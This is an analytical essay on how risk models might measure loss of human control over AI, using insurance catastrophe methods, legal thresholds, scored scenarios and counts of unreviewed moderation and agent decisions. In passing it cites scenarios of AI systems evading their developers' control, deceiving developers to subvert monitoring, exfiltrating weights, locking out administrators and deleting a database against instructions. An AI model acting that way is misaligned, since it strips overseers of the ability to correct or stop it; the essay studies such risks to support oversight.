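# Measuring loss of human control as an output of a risk model

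## What a risk model reports and what losing control means

Catastrophe models are computer programs that estimate how much damage disasters such as floods, hurricanes and earthquakes will do, and how often. Insurers use them to set prices and to decide how much money to hold in reserve. The output is a set of amounts, usually in money and sometimes in deaths, each with a probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have adapted a related method, probabilistic risk assessment, to advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some AI risks are fairly easy to express in these terms. A cyberattack that closes a port, for example, has a cost in dollars. Loss of human control over AI systems, and over the decisions that people hand to them, is harder to express this way. If a country's banks, hospitals and ministries came to run on decisions that nobody could check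 or undo, people would have lost something, possibly something enormous, even if there were no physical damage, and it is not obvious what number a model should report for that loss.

### A catastrophe model in miniature

A catastrophe model needs a list of possible events, a list of the things they could damage, and a rule for how badly each event would damage each thing. Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology* describes the procedure. An insurer enters every policy it has sold, with the location, age, construction material and replacement cost of each building. The program then calculates the losses from every event in its catalogue across all the policies and produces an event loss table. Here is an invented one for a coastal town.

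| Event | Yearly rate | Loss if it happens | Rate × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great flood | 0.01 | $200 million | $2 million |
| Severe storm | 0.04 | $50 million | $2 million |
| Hailstorm | 0.20 | $10 million | $2 million |

A rate of 0.01 means one great flood per hundred years on average. The last column adds up to the average annual loss, $6 million. *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* (Homer and Li, 2017) gives this formula for tables of this kind. An insurer would have to collect that much each year, before costs and profit, to break even in the long run. No actual year costs $6 million, and about 78% of years have no events. Hail and the great flood each contribute $2 million to the average, although hail is a nuisance and the flood might bankrupt the insurer.

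The exceedance curve distinguishes them by giving, for each size of loss, the yearly probability of a larger one. Homer and Li describe the usual assumption, a Poisson distribution, under which events arrive independently at a constant average rate. The chance of at least one event in a year is then 1 − exp(−r), where r is the combined yearly rate of all events that cause a loss above the chosen size. Only the great flood costs more than $100 million, so the probability of exceeding that sum is 1 − exp(−0.01), or about 1.0%. The flood and the severe storm both cost more than $20 million, and their rates add up to 0.05, which gives about 4.9%. The return period is one divided by the probability, or roughly 100 years for a loss above $100 million and 20 years for one above $20 million. AM Best, which rates the finances of insurers, asks them for their 100-year wind loss and their 250-year earthquake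 loss.

Both points describe the largest single event in a year. Actuaries draw a separate curve for the year's total, and Homer and Li warn that people often confuse the two curves. If two severe storms each cost the town $50 million in the same year, the largest event is $50 million and the year's total is $100 million. Anyone who wants to report loss of control will also have to choose between the worst incident and the year's total.

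### Six requirements for a loss measure

The dollar in that table is the model's loss measure, the quantity in which the model reports how bad an outcome is. Its role is easy to overlook, but anything that replaced it would have to supply six things.

1. A defined unit. Fifty million dollars means the same to everyone who reads the table. Homer and Li mention that the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund takes a weighted average of five different models, which is possible only because all five report dollars.
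2. A zero point. The town's loss is zero when no building suffers damage. Nobody has ever had complete control over an economy or a government, so "no control lost" needs some other baseline.
3. An ordering of outcomes. A loss of $200 million is worse than one of $50 million. It is much less clear whether a hospital that cannot override its scheduling software is worse off than a court that cannot override its sentencing tool.
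4. A rule for adding across places and people. Average annual losses add up, according to Oasis LMF. Points on the exceedance curve do not, as Verisk's *Modeling Fundamentals Combining Loss Metrics* explains. Take a second, identical town. Simple addition would suggest a $400 million loss once a century. If the towns lie on different coasts and flood independently, both great floods fall in the same year only about once in 10,000 years. If they share a coast, one surge may hit both. Two hospitals that rely on the same AI system raise the same question.
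5. Something observable. A loss adjuster can visit the town and check the repair bills.
6. A way to attach a loss to an event. The storm has a date, and the adjuster can tell storm damage from ordinary wear. Without this there is no row in the table and nothing for a rate to count.

A measure that meets only some of these can still be useful. Calculating the average annual loss involves multiplying and adding, so it needs a proper unit. An exceedance curve needs only events that can be counted and put in order of severity. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021) reproduces the Saffir-Simpson scale, which sorts hurricanes into five categories by wind speed. A forecaster can state the yearly chance of a category 4 hurricane or worse without knowing how many category 2 hurricanes equal one category 4.

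### Active and passive loss of control

Loss of control has no settled definition. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) looked for one in the AI literature and in other safety-critical industries and found none. In aviation, the phrase can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and in cybersecurity, that someone has gained unauthorised access to personal data. Writers on AI disagree about several points, including whether people can recover control, and legal definitions also differ on this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

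The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, for instance by obscuring what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems and then stop overseeing them. The decisions may be too opaque, complex or fast to check, or people may simply trust the system, a tendency that many experiments on "automation bias" have found. Competition also pushes companies and governments to delegate more than they otherwise would.

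Most research concerns the active form. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication in models released up to mid-2025. On that evidence they judged active loss of control "weakly plausible", a label they explained is not a probability. They did not cover the passive form. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities from the country's AI safety institute, covers both forms and describes assessing them as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". The passive form is harder for a risk model to handle because every system may be doing exactly what its operators asked, so there is no malfunction to record.

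### Disempowerment without an incident

Passive loss of control on a large enough scale becomes disempowerment, which is a lasting fall in people's influence over the outcomes that matter to them, whether or not they come to harm in other ways. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument that this could happen. They start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well, and give two reasons. First, people steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Second, the systems depend on people. Labour receives around 60% of US national output, and a government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and cooperative.

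If AI does the work better and more cheaply, institutions no longer need people to do it, and people lose much of their ability to steer those institutions deliberately. A strike, for example, has little force when nobody needs the workers. Firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind firms that do not. Fixing one problem can also weaken human influence elsewhere. If the state supports unemployed citizens out of AI profits, they come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. All of this can happen without a breakthrough in AI or an AI system that seeks power, because ordinary people and institutions can erode human influence just by following their local incentives.

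Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. Relative disempowerment is harder to capture in a model that measures outcomes in money, because the model would show a gain.

This argument rests on incentives and does not measure how much influence people have lost so far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. That is a fair challenge to how far the drift would go, but it matters less for measurement, because a drift that stopped halfway would still leave a loss of influence to measure.

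Kulveit and colleagues call for metrics such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, AI's share of national output, and the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. They also admit that there is often no external reference point (the zero point in requirement 2) for judging how well a social system serves people. And they leave open how to tell AI that helps people decide from AI that displaces them, since a rising fraction of AI-made decisions could mean either. Their metrics are therefore best read as indicators that probably move with loss of control but don't measure it directly.

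Disempowerment can also describe a single person. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, treats users as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that, among other things, their beliefs about reality are inaccurate. Someone could be in that state for an afternoon. Adding up many such cases would not show how much say a population has over its economy, so requirement 4, the rule for adding, is hard to meet here.

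### What people have when they have control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even long discussions of losing control rarely define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals would not have come about anyway. This excludes the sunrise, which happens whether or not anyone wants it to, and winning a lottery, which nobody can do reliably without cheating.

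Control requires four things. Someone must be able to choose and revise goals. There must be a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and intervening. The people or machines that carry out parts of the job must have goals that fit the overall one. And there must be enough options to respond to whatever happens in the environment, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called "requisite variety". A thermostat, for example, fails if its heater is too weak for a blizzard or if it reads the temperature only once a year.

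Chin and colleagues find the same weakness at Klarna, a payments company whose AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and settled routine queries in under two minutes. Service on unusual cases then got worse, and the company promised to rehire staff. They also give an example of a working loop for humanity as a whole. Scientists detected the thinning of the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover.

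On this account, control comes in degrees and depends on who has it and at what level. The iceberg opened five of the *Titanic*'s watertight compartments, and the crew lost the ship. Had it opened four, they would have lost control of those compartments but kept control of the ship. Damage and AI power are both unreliable signs of lost control. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control without anyone being hurt, as with a broken thermostat in mild weather, and without AI gaining the control they lose. A court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, for example, has lost some control over its own work, but no AI has gained it.

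The account helps identify what to examine, because an observer can assess sensing, deciding and intervening separately, but it provides no unit of measurement or zero point. Chin and colleagues deliberately leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context, and their definition covers both a skidding lorry and the surrender of a government. A risk model that adopted it unchanged would count many everyday incidents as losses of control.

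They also consider a more radical objection, from social theorists who hold that outsiders can perturb a social system but never command it. They reply that someone who can perturb a system well enough to get the results they want is in control, "imperfectly, but meaningfully". That seems right, but if control was never complete, zero loss has to mean the level of control that existed on some date, which someone has to choose.

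### A level and an event

A level is how much control people have at a given time, and an event is a sudden drop in that level. Suppose that staff at a benefits office can catch and reverse 90 of every 100 wrong decisions. In one future, a software change locks them out overnight and the figure falls to 40. In another, experienced staff retire one by one and the figure falls to 40 over ten years, by five points a year. The overnight change has a date and a size, so it could be listed in an event table. Because no year of the slow decline contains a distinct event to count, it is hard to assign the decline an event rate.

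*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses separate notation for the level of human agency and the probability of permanently losing it. Agency varies over time from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence). Permanent loss is an event that occurs only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it, so a low level of agency is not enough on its own. The scale is only shorthand, with no procedure for assigning values, and it does not specify how influence is spread among people.

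*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as something that no single agent or defining event brings about. Yet its flowchart for that risk includes AI displacing human labour as an "event", although this would presumably take years. Flood modellers handle slow change better. They treat a rising sea as something that raises the rates of floods, rather than as a disaster with its own yearly rate. A risk model might treat a falling level of human control similarly, as something that makes other accidents more frequent or harder to stop, but its results would then show those accidents and not the level of control itself.

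There are five competing proposals for the missing measure of lost control. The most conservative keeps the familiar units by converting lost control into the deaths and financial losses it would cause. A second counts the consequential decisions that AI systems make with no human reviewer who would notice a bad one and could stop or reverse it in time. A decision is consequential if it significantly affects people's lives, rights, safety or resources. A third tests whether an institution can take back a function it has delegated to an AI system, within a stated time and at a stated cost and quality. A fourth measures how concentrated decision-making is by finding the smallest group that can settle a collective decision without anyone else's agreement. The fifth, which is the most direct and the most abstract, measures people's power itself, defined as their ability to reach a wide range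 of possible goals.

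## Reporting the consequences in deaths, money or severity classes

The first proposal is to keep measuring losses in deaths and money, and to treat loss of control as one more cause of those losses, as a flood model treats a weak levee.

Deaths and money are practical units because governments already count deaths, insurers already count damage, and anyone can check the figures afterwards and compare them across hazards. Suppose the coastal town from the earlier table hands its harbour gates to an AI system. A modeller estimates that once in 50 years the system will lock out the staff and cause $30 million of damage. The modeller can add this to the table as a new row with a rate of 0.02 per year, without having to define control. The average annual loss then rises from $6 million to $6.6 million, and the yearly probability of an event costing more than $20 million rises from about 4.9%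 to 6.8%.

Another argument, based on principle, is that control matters to a regulator when its loss hurts someone. If hospital staff cannot override their scheduling software but every patient is seen on time, it is hard to say what the regulator should fix. If patients die waiting, the model already counts the deaths, and adding lost control as a separate loss would count the same harm twice.

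A model like this can estimate the value of human control in money. For example, if an unsupervised payment system has a 1% chance each year of a $10 billion error, the expected loss is $100 million a year. If staff would stop nine out of ten such errors, the expected loss falls to $10 million, so their control is worth $90 million a year.

### Loss of control in two legal texts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) treats loss of control as one possible cause of catastrophic harm, and measures that harm in casualties and dollars. The law applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage,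 in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, by carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. Loss of control is on the list only if it causes death or bodily injury. An amendment narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis of the bill by the California Legislature. If a model ran outside its developer's control for a month and injured nobody, the developer would have nothing to report under that heading. Another heading, which requires no injury, might apply if the model deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. But the deception has to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic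 risk, which is defined by the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

The law's thresholds apply to a "single incident" rather than the year's total, so a risk model needs to track losses per incident. Two separate $600 million incidents would both stay below the threshold. The law also sets separate thresholds for deaths and property damage, with no way to combine them, so an incident that kills 30 people and destroys $900 million of property crosses neither. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

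The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to comply with the EU's AI Act. It defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition has no unit or threshold, such as a number of deaths or euros, and does not distinguish losing that ability for a minute from losing it for a decade.

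Companies that sign the code must still estimate how severe the harm would be. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code lets them use a label such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix of likelihood and impact, or a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros. They sort models into tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and must define those tiers by the models' capabilities. A tier therefore doesn't specify how much control people have kept. The chapter lists difficulty of reversal among the features that can make a risk systemic, but provides no scale for it.

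The code's reporting deadlines come closest to a ranking of losses. The European Commission allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The order may reflect how quickly the authorities need to respond rather than how severe each incident is. The breach category includes a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of secure storage, even if no one is hurt, whereas California's equivalent requires death or injury.

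### Twelve scenarios on a dollar scale

Stix and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to put loss of control on a scale of damage. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Before scoring, they dropped the 28 that lacked enough detail to support an estimate of economic impact, so the choice of loss measure limited the scoring to 12 scenarios.

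Stix and colleagues scored the 12 scenarios from 0 to 100 on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. It does not cover repairing the damage or whether people regain control afterwards. They used economic impact as a proxy for both, reasoning that worse and longer disasters cost more, as studies of blackouts, heatwaves and recessions suggest. Because the scenarios rarely contain enough detail to put a separate dollar figure on persistence, they used the same figure on both axes. Every point therefore lies on the diagonal, and the two axes show a single measurement. They list cases where severity and persistence diverge as a subject for future research.

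The score is logarithmic:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

A loss of $1 scores 0 and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. Each additional ten points means a loss roughly thirty times larger. The table applies the formula to their estimates.

| Scenario | Basis of the estimate | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system hacks banks and bribes staff | "Billions" stolen, as in the story | $3 billion | 64 |
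| Email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | Extra medical bills in the US | $6.3 billion a year | 66 |
| AI systems impose blackouts | Value of undelivered electricity | $2.3 trillion | 84 |
| AI-directed military escalation in Asia | Estimates for a war over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| Security AI locks out administrators | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole US | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
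| AI-assisted bioweapons | Cost of COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| Shutdown of an automated economy | First three years of the Great Depression | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| Engineered virus kills 25–35% of humanity | $50,000 per life | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | World wealth, and a price per life | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

Stix and colleagues divide their scale into three classes. They took the lower threshold from the US government's 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Adjusted for inflation, that is about $1.4 billion, or 62 on the scale. They call anything below this threshold "deviation" and do not count it as loss of control. Their examples are a coding assistant that deleted a company's database against instructions and a shopping agent that bought something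 without asking. "Bounded" loss of control falls between the threshold and existential catastrophe, and includes eight of the 12 scenarios. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and total, and all four scenarios in it are extinctions. The lower threshold could have been different, since the same assessment used $100 million for floods and earthquakes.

The three ordered classes are enough for a rough exceedance curve, as hurricane categories are. The scores cannot be added, because two $3 billion thefts score 64 each but 66 together. A modeller can instead record losses in dollars in the event table and use the scores only for display.

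The dollars are much softer than the table suggests. For the administrators' lockout, Hurricane Sandy gives $1.28 trillion and Hurricane Maria gives $25.4 trillion, and the published figure is the average. The price of a life matters even more. If California's two thresholds were equally bad, they would imply $20 million for each person killed or seriously injured, 400 times the $50,000 behind the pandemic estimate. (The law itself does not equate them.)

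Some of the conversions also leave out most of what went wrong. In the email story, people gradually become more anxious about writing to each other and easier to offend, and it takes years for everyone to notice. Stix and colleagues assume that one more American adult in a hundred develops an anxiety disorder and count the cost of treatment. That figure doesn't include the harm of a population losing the habit of frank conversation without choosing to. They fairly describe the estimate as conservative, but a higher estimate of medical costs would still omit that harm.

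Stix and colleagues exclude disempowerment from their study because of its "uncertain nature", but two of their four extinction entries come from arguments about disempowerment, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Joseph Carlsmith. Both philosophers regard extinction as a likely way for disempowerment to happen, so the study counts both entries as extinction. It lists as open questions how to quantify disempowerment without extinction and how likely each scenario is, so it supplies the losses for an event loss table but not the rates.

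### A yes/no endpoint

Another version of the approach assigns no monetary value and records only whether a worst-case outcome has occurred. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes three such outcomes: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. Permanent disempowerment is a loss of influence that humanity has no realistic way to reverse, and it could happen while everyone is alive and well off.

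The loss is then 1 if an endpoint occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected loss equals the endpoint's probability. This doesn't require putting a price on a life or deciding how many blackouts are as bad as one war. Surveys that ask experts for the probability of extinction or disempowerment already use this form.

This version also exposes an assumption hidden in the dollar method. Let E be the event that humanity reaches at least one endpoint, and C a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused through AI. Then

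P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

The second term includes gradual disempowerment with no disaster along the way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a modeller may omit it only by explicitly assuming its probability is zero. Anyone whose event table lists only blackouts, pandemics and wars makes that assumption, usually without stating it.

It is hard to prove that a loss of control is permanent. People who have not regained control by a certain date might still do so ten years later, so an observer would have to show why they will remain unable to. A low value on the paper's 0-to-1 agency scale does not show this either, because it describes only people's present influence.

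### A prosperous society that cannot change course

Both versions have trouble with a case that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* raises, in which a large and healthy population has permanently lost its influence. An example would be a country where AI systems draft the budget, decide court cases and allocate housing. Incomes grow by 3% a year and people live longer than their parents did. Elections continue, but ministers no longer understand the systems well enough to change what they do, and every attempt to replace them has failed. The country reached this point over thirty years, through a series of handovers that each made sense at the time.

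This country has lost nothing measurable in deaths or money. California's law would not cover the situation because there is no single incident. A European developer might decide that the situation meets the code's definition and could write "critical" in its assessment, but the damage in euros would still be zero. Stix and colleagues suggest wellbeing as a possible alternative to economic impact, but that measure would also show no loss if the citizens were content.

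Defenders can answer that the country is exposed to future mistakes, and that a good model would price them, as with the $90 million of staff supervision. This captures part of the loss, but how much depends entirely on how often the systems go wrong. If they never make an expensive error, the model assigns the loss of control a dollar value of zero.

The yes/no version stays at 0 for thirty years and changes to 1 when the last realistic way to regain control disappears. Until then, a country that has lost nearly all its influence but kept one narrow way of restoring it gets the same result as a country that has lost none. A model could also report the probability of reaching the endpoint, which would rise during those thirty years. But someone would have to estimate how that probability depends on the influence people have left, and to do that they would need to measure the influence.

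Whether the zero is acceptable depends on whether control matters apart from the harm it prevents. Someone who judges a government purely by results can accept it, but someone who thinks people are entitled to run their own affairs, even badly, cannot. Loss data will not settle their disagreement.

The defenders' best reply is that a crude measure people can observe is more useful than a refined one they can't. A court can count the injured, and a company can usually tell within 15 days whether anyone was hurt, but nobody has a way to measure agency. Stix and colleagues chose economic impact because it is "standardized and readily available", though they concede that it may not be the perfect proxy.

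This argument seems right for incidents like the harbour lockout but is less convincing for the rest. The 12 estimates rest on analogies with hurricanes, depressions and past pandemics rather than on observations. The argument doesn't apply to the yes/no endpoint, because nobody can observe permanence. The dollar measure is also biased, because it misses passive loss of control wherever the systems perform well, which is also where people have the most reason to keep delegating. A model can report deaths and dollars for the incidents that cause them, but a zero should not be read as evidence that people are still in control.

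## Counting consequential decisions made without human oversight

The second proposal is to report the share of consequential decisions that lack effective human oversight. That share would be close to 100% for public decisions in the prosperous country that cannot change course, even though there would be no deaths or financial losses.

The share of consequential decisions made without human oversight runs from 0%, where a person would catch any bad decision in time, to 100%, where nobody would. It therefore has a zero point, which most measures of control lack, and it doesn't require a price for a human life. The data often exist already, because software that makes decisions usually logs them, and many organisations also log who approved what. Shares from different institutions can also be averaged, weighted by how much each institution's decisions matter. If 20% of a bank's decisions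 and 60% of a hospital's lack oversight, and the bank's decisions matter three times as much in total, the combined share is 30%.

Kulveit and colleagues left open the problem of distinguishing AI that helps people decide from AI that displaces them. Counting decisions by whether a human oversaw them, rather than by who drafted them, also avoids part of this problem. If an AI system drafts a loan decision and a loan officer checks it properly, the decision counts as overseen.

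### A weighted share

A simple version of the measure is

share = Σ wᵢ(1 − eᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of decision i, meaning how much it matters, and eᵢ is the effectiveness of its oversight. Effectiveness is the probability that human review would notice the decision if it were bad, and would stop or reverse it in time. It is 0 for a decision that nobody looks at and 1 for a decision with a perfect reviewer.

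The sums include decisions by people as well as by AI systems, and count people's own decisions as overseen. For a court whose judges decide 10,000 cases and whose software decides 100 minor ones unchecked, this gives a share of decisions made without oversight of about 1%. Counting only the software's decisions would give 100%, which describes the court less accurately.

Suppose that in one month a country's online platforms remove 1,000,000 pieces of content and its benefits office refuses 2,000 claims. Humans review 10% of the removals and 90% of the refusals. Assume for now that every review is effective, and that one refusal matters as much as 1,000 removals.

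| | Content removals | Benefit denials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 1,002,000 |
| Decisions without review | 900,000 | 200 | 900,200 |
| Weight of each decision | 1 | 1,000 | |
| Total weight | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Weight without review | 900,000 | 200,000 | 1,100,000 |

About 90% of decisions lack oversight if all are counted equally, and about 37% if they are weighted. The unweighted share almost entirely reflects content removals. If the benefits office stopped reviewing its denials altogether, the unweighted share would rise from 89.8% to 90.0%, while the weighted share would rise from 37% to 97%.

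The weighted share also depends heavily on the assumption that every review works. If the benefits office's reviewers would catch only half of the bad denials they look at, the share is 67%. Appeals can also provide oversight after a decision is made. If every review works and appeals would correct half of the bad removals that nobody reviewed, the share is 22%. The same log of decisions can therefore give 22%, 37% or 67%, depending on catch rates that are hard to measure and probably aren't in the log.

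### Choosing the weights and the unit

Someone has to choose how many content removals matter as much as one benefit denial, because the logs contain no evidence for 1,000 or any other number. In this example, that choice can move the result almost anywhere between 10% and 90%.

| Weight of one benefit denial, in content removals | Share without oversight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 100 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
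| 10,000 | 14% |
| Removals not counted at all | 10% |

A regulator could avoid choosing a number by setting a legal threshold. *When is a decision automated* explains that European protection against automated decisions relies on the concepts of "solely automated" decisions in the EU's data protection law and "high-risk" systems in its AI Act. These are roughly yes/no versions of e and w, respectively. A regulator who classed benefit denials as high-risk, but not content removals, would report 10%. Different firms could apply such a rule fairly consistently, but the count would omit every decision below the threshold, including the removal of a candidate's posts in the week before an election.

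The weights could also be in money. They would measure the amount at stake in each decision, whereas the first proposal measures the damage that follows. An AI system that allocates $1 billion of housing without error still contributes its full weight if nobody could have corrected it, so the share includes the passive loss of control that the first proposal misses.

The drawback of the share is that it doesn't distinguish an excellent system from a terrible one. Reliable systems do need less checking, which matters when deciding where to send reviewers, and someone who cares only about harm will object to the share on those grounds. The objection seems weaker against a measure of control, since a reliable system that nobody can correct is still outside people's control.

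The unit of counting is a choice, as the weight is. If a platform suspends an account and 500 posts vanish with it, that could count as one decision or 501. A benefit denial that lasts a year could count as one refusal or twelve missed payments. Counting payments turns the 2,000 denials into 24,000, and if each keeps a weight of 1,000, the weighted share falls from 37% to 13%. Dividing the weight by twelve brings it back to 37%. Splitting a decision therefore doesn't change the weighted share as long as its total weight reflects its consequences rather than the number of log entries, but it does change an unweighted count.

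Decisions made by applying a rule are harder to count. Suppose an employee bans a battery model from a marketplace, and software then removes two million listings for it. That could count as one human decision or two million unreviewed ones. If the software only matches a product code, the employee arguably made all two million. If the rule bans "misleading" listings and the software judges which ones mislead, the employee decided rather little. Much real moderation falls between these cases, and the log entries would look the same for all of them.

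The share can also rise without people losing control over anything. Before large platforms used software to screen every post, nobody screened them all by hand, so the software added unreviewed decisions that people had never made. A share of 0% is therefore an ideal, not a description of the past. The change in the share over time, for a fixed list of functions, is a more informative measure of lost control than its level. An organisation could also lower its share by logging many trivial decisions under an employee's name. Publishing the numerator, the total weight of decisions made without oversight, alongside the share would reveal this.

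### Billions of moderation decisions

The largest real count comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online platforms. A platform that restricts a user's content or account must explain the decision in a "statement of reasons" and send a copy to the European Commission, which publishes it in the DSA Transparency Database. In early September 2026, the database's front page showed 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 active platforms over the previous 180 days, with 43% of the decisions fully automated. That is about 21 million decisions a day, and about 1.6 billion fully automated decisions over the whole period. The Commission's total in early August was about 3.4 billion.

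The European Commission's technical specification, *API and Schema*, requires platforms to state in each entry the kind of restriction, the grounds for it, whether software detected the content, and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. Restrictions range from a label on a post to the termination of an account, so a modeller could use the kind of restriction to weight decisions roughly by severity. But the schema has no fields for how many people would have seen the content, how much income the user lost, or whether anyone checked an automated decision afterwards.

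Most entries in the database have little to do with public debate. *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a monthly re-aggregation of the database, shows that a few marketplaces dominate it and that Google Shopping removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month. The 43% therefore depends heavily on how shopping sites handle listings. Removing a kettle listing and closing a journalist's account each count as one entry.

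The labels are a bigger problem. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares all 630 million entries that eight large social media platforms filed for the second half of 2025 with the summary reports that the same platforms must publish for that period. Both records have used matching categories since July 2025, and the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents such consistency checks as a benefit of the change.

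The table shows some of the findings. The two middle columns should match, because both count actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their own rules. The last column describes all of a platform's database entries.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report | Label on database entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million | None fully automated |
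| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million | None fully automated |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million | 99% partially automated |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million | 91% fully automated |
| X | None | 20.9 million | Nearly all not automated |

Facebook and Instagram marked no entries as fully automated, although their reports describe extensive automated moderation. Pinterest's report also describes a very high level of fully automated action that its database labels do not reflect. X filed only about 220,000 entries, all about illegal content, and marked nearly all of them as involving no automation. Yet it acted on practically all of that content the day it appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible.

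These errors are large enough to hide any real trend. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, filed 38% of the eight platforms' entries. If it relabelled half of them as fully automated, the fully automated share across the eight platforms would rise by 19 percentage points without any change in moderation. Some decisions are also missing from the total. YouTube's database entries include about 170,000 own-initiative actions on users' content, while its report gives about 30 million.

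Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate workflows inside the companies produce the two records, and that platforms interpret the same words differently. The specification does not define its three labels (solely, partially and non-automated moderation), and they ask the Commission to define them explicitly. The exercise was still useful. Outsiders found these discrepancies only because the law requires two public records of the same decisions, which is more than most industries provide.

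The database also leaves out every decision to let content stay up. The summary reports give some idea of the gap through a statistic called recall, the share of rule-breaking content that an automated system finds. Facebook reported 52% and Instagram 73%. YouTube reported 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements, which are so far apart that they probably don't measure the same thing. If a system examines rule-breaking content and wrongly leaves it up, that is also a decision without oversight, and a count of removals doesn't include it.

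Automated removals can sometimes be corrected on appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, or 30% of the 165 million that users appealed. Independent dispute bodies looked at only about 1,800 cases in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed. In the formula, a working appeal raises e above zero even if nobody reviewed the original decision.

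We can't work out from these numbers how far above zero the figure is. The reversals cover two years and the 3.8 billion statements cover six months, so dividing one by the other would be meaningless. The 30% is not an error rate for moderation as a whole, because users choose which decisions to appeal. The Commission's figures also combine automated decisions with human ones and don't show how long the reversals took. The delay matters because a reversal after three weeks may be useless for a post about yesterday's protest, even if it would be fine for a holiday photograph.

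### Nearly a million actions by AI agents

AI agents are systems that act by using software tools, for example to run code or send messages. No comparable law makes their developers publish each action. The closest thing to a count is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's Claude models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as opening a file.

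A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. That share was 87% for calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. About 80% of all calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Only 0.8% of calls seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

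One decision can take many tool calls, so the 73% figure for calls does not imply that 27% of agents' decisions lack oversight. Suppose an agent at the benefits office handles a claim in 30 calls, using 29 to fetch records, read payslips and look up rules, and the last to send the refusal. Only 3% of its calls are irreversible, but all 30 serve a single decision, whether the claimant gets the money, and the irreversible call is the one that delivers it. Anthropic could not link the calls in its sample into sessions, so it could not group them into decisions. The sample also gives extra weight to jobs with many small steps, and software engineering makes up nearly half of it.

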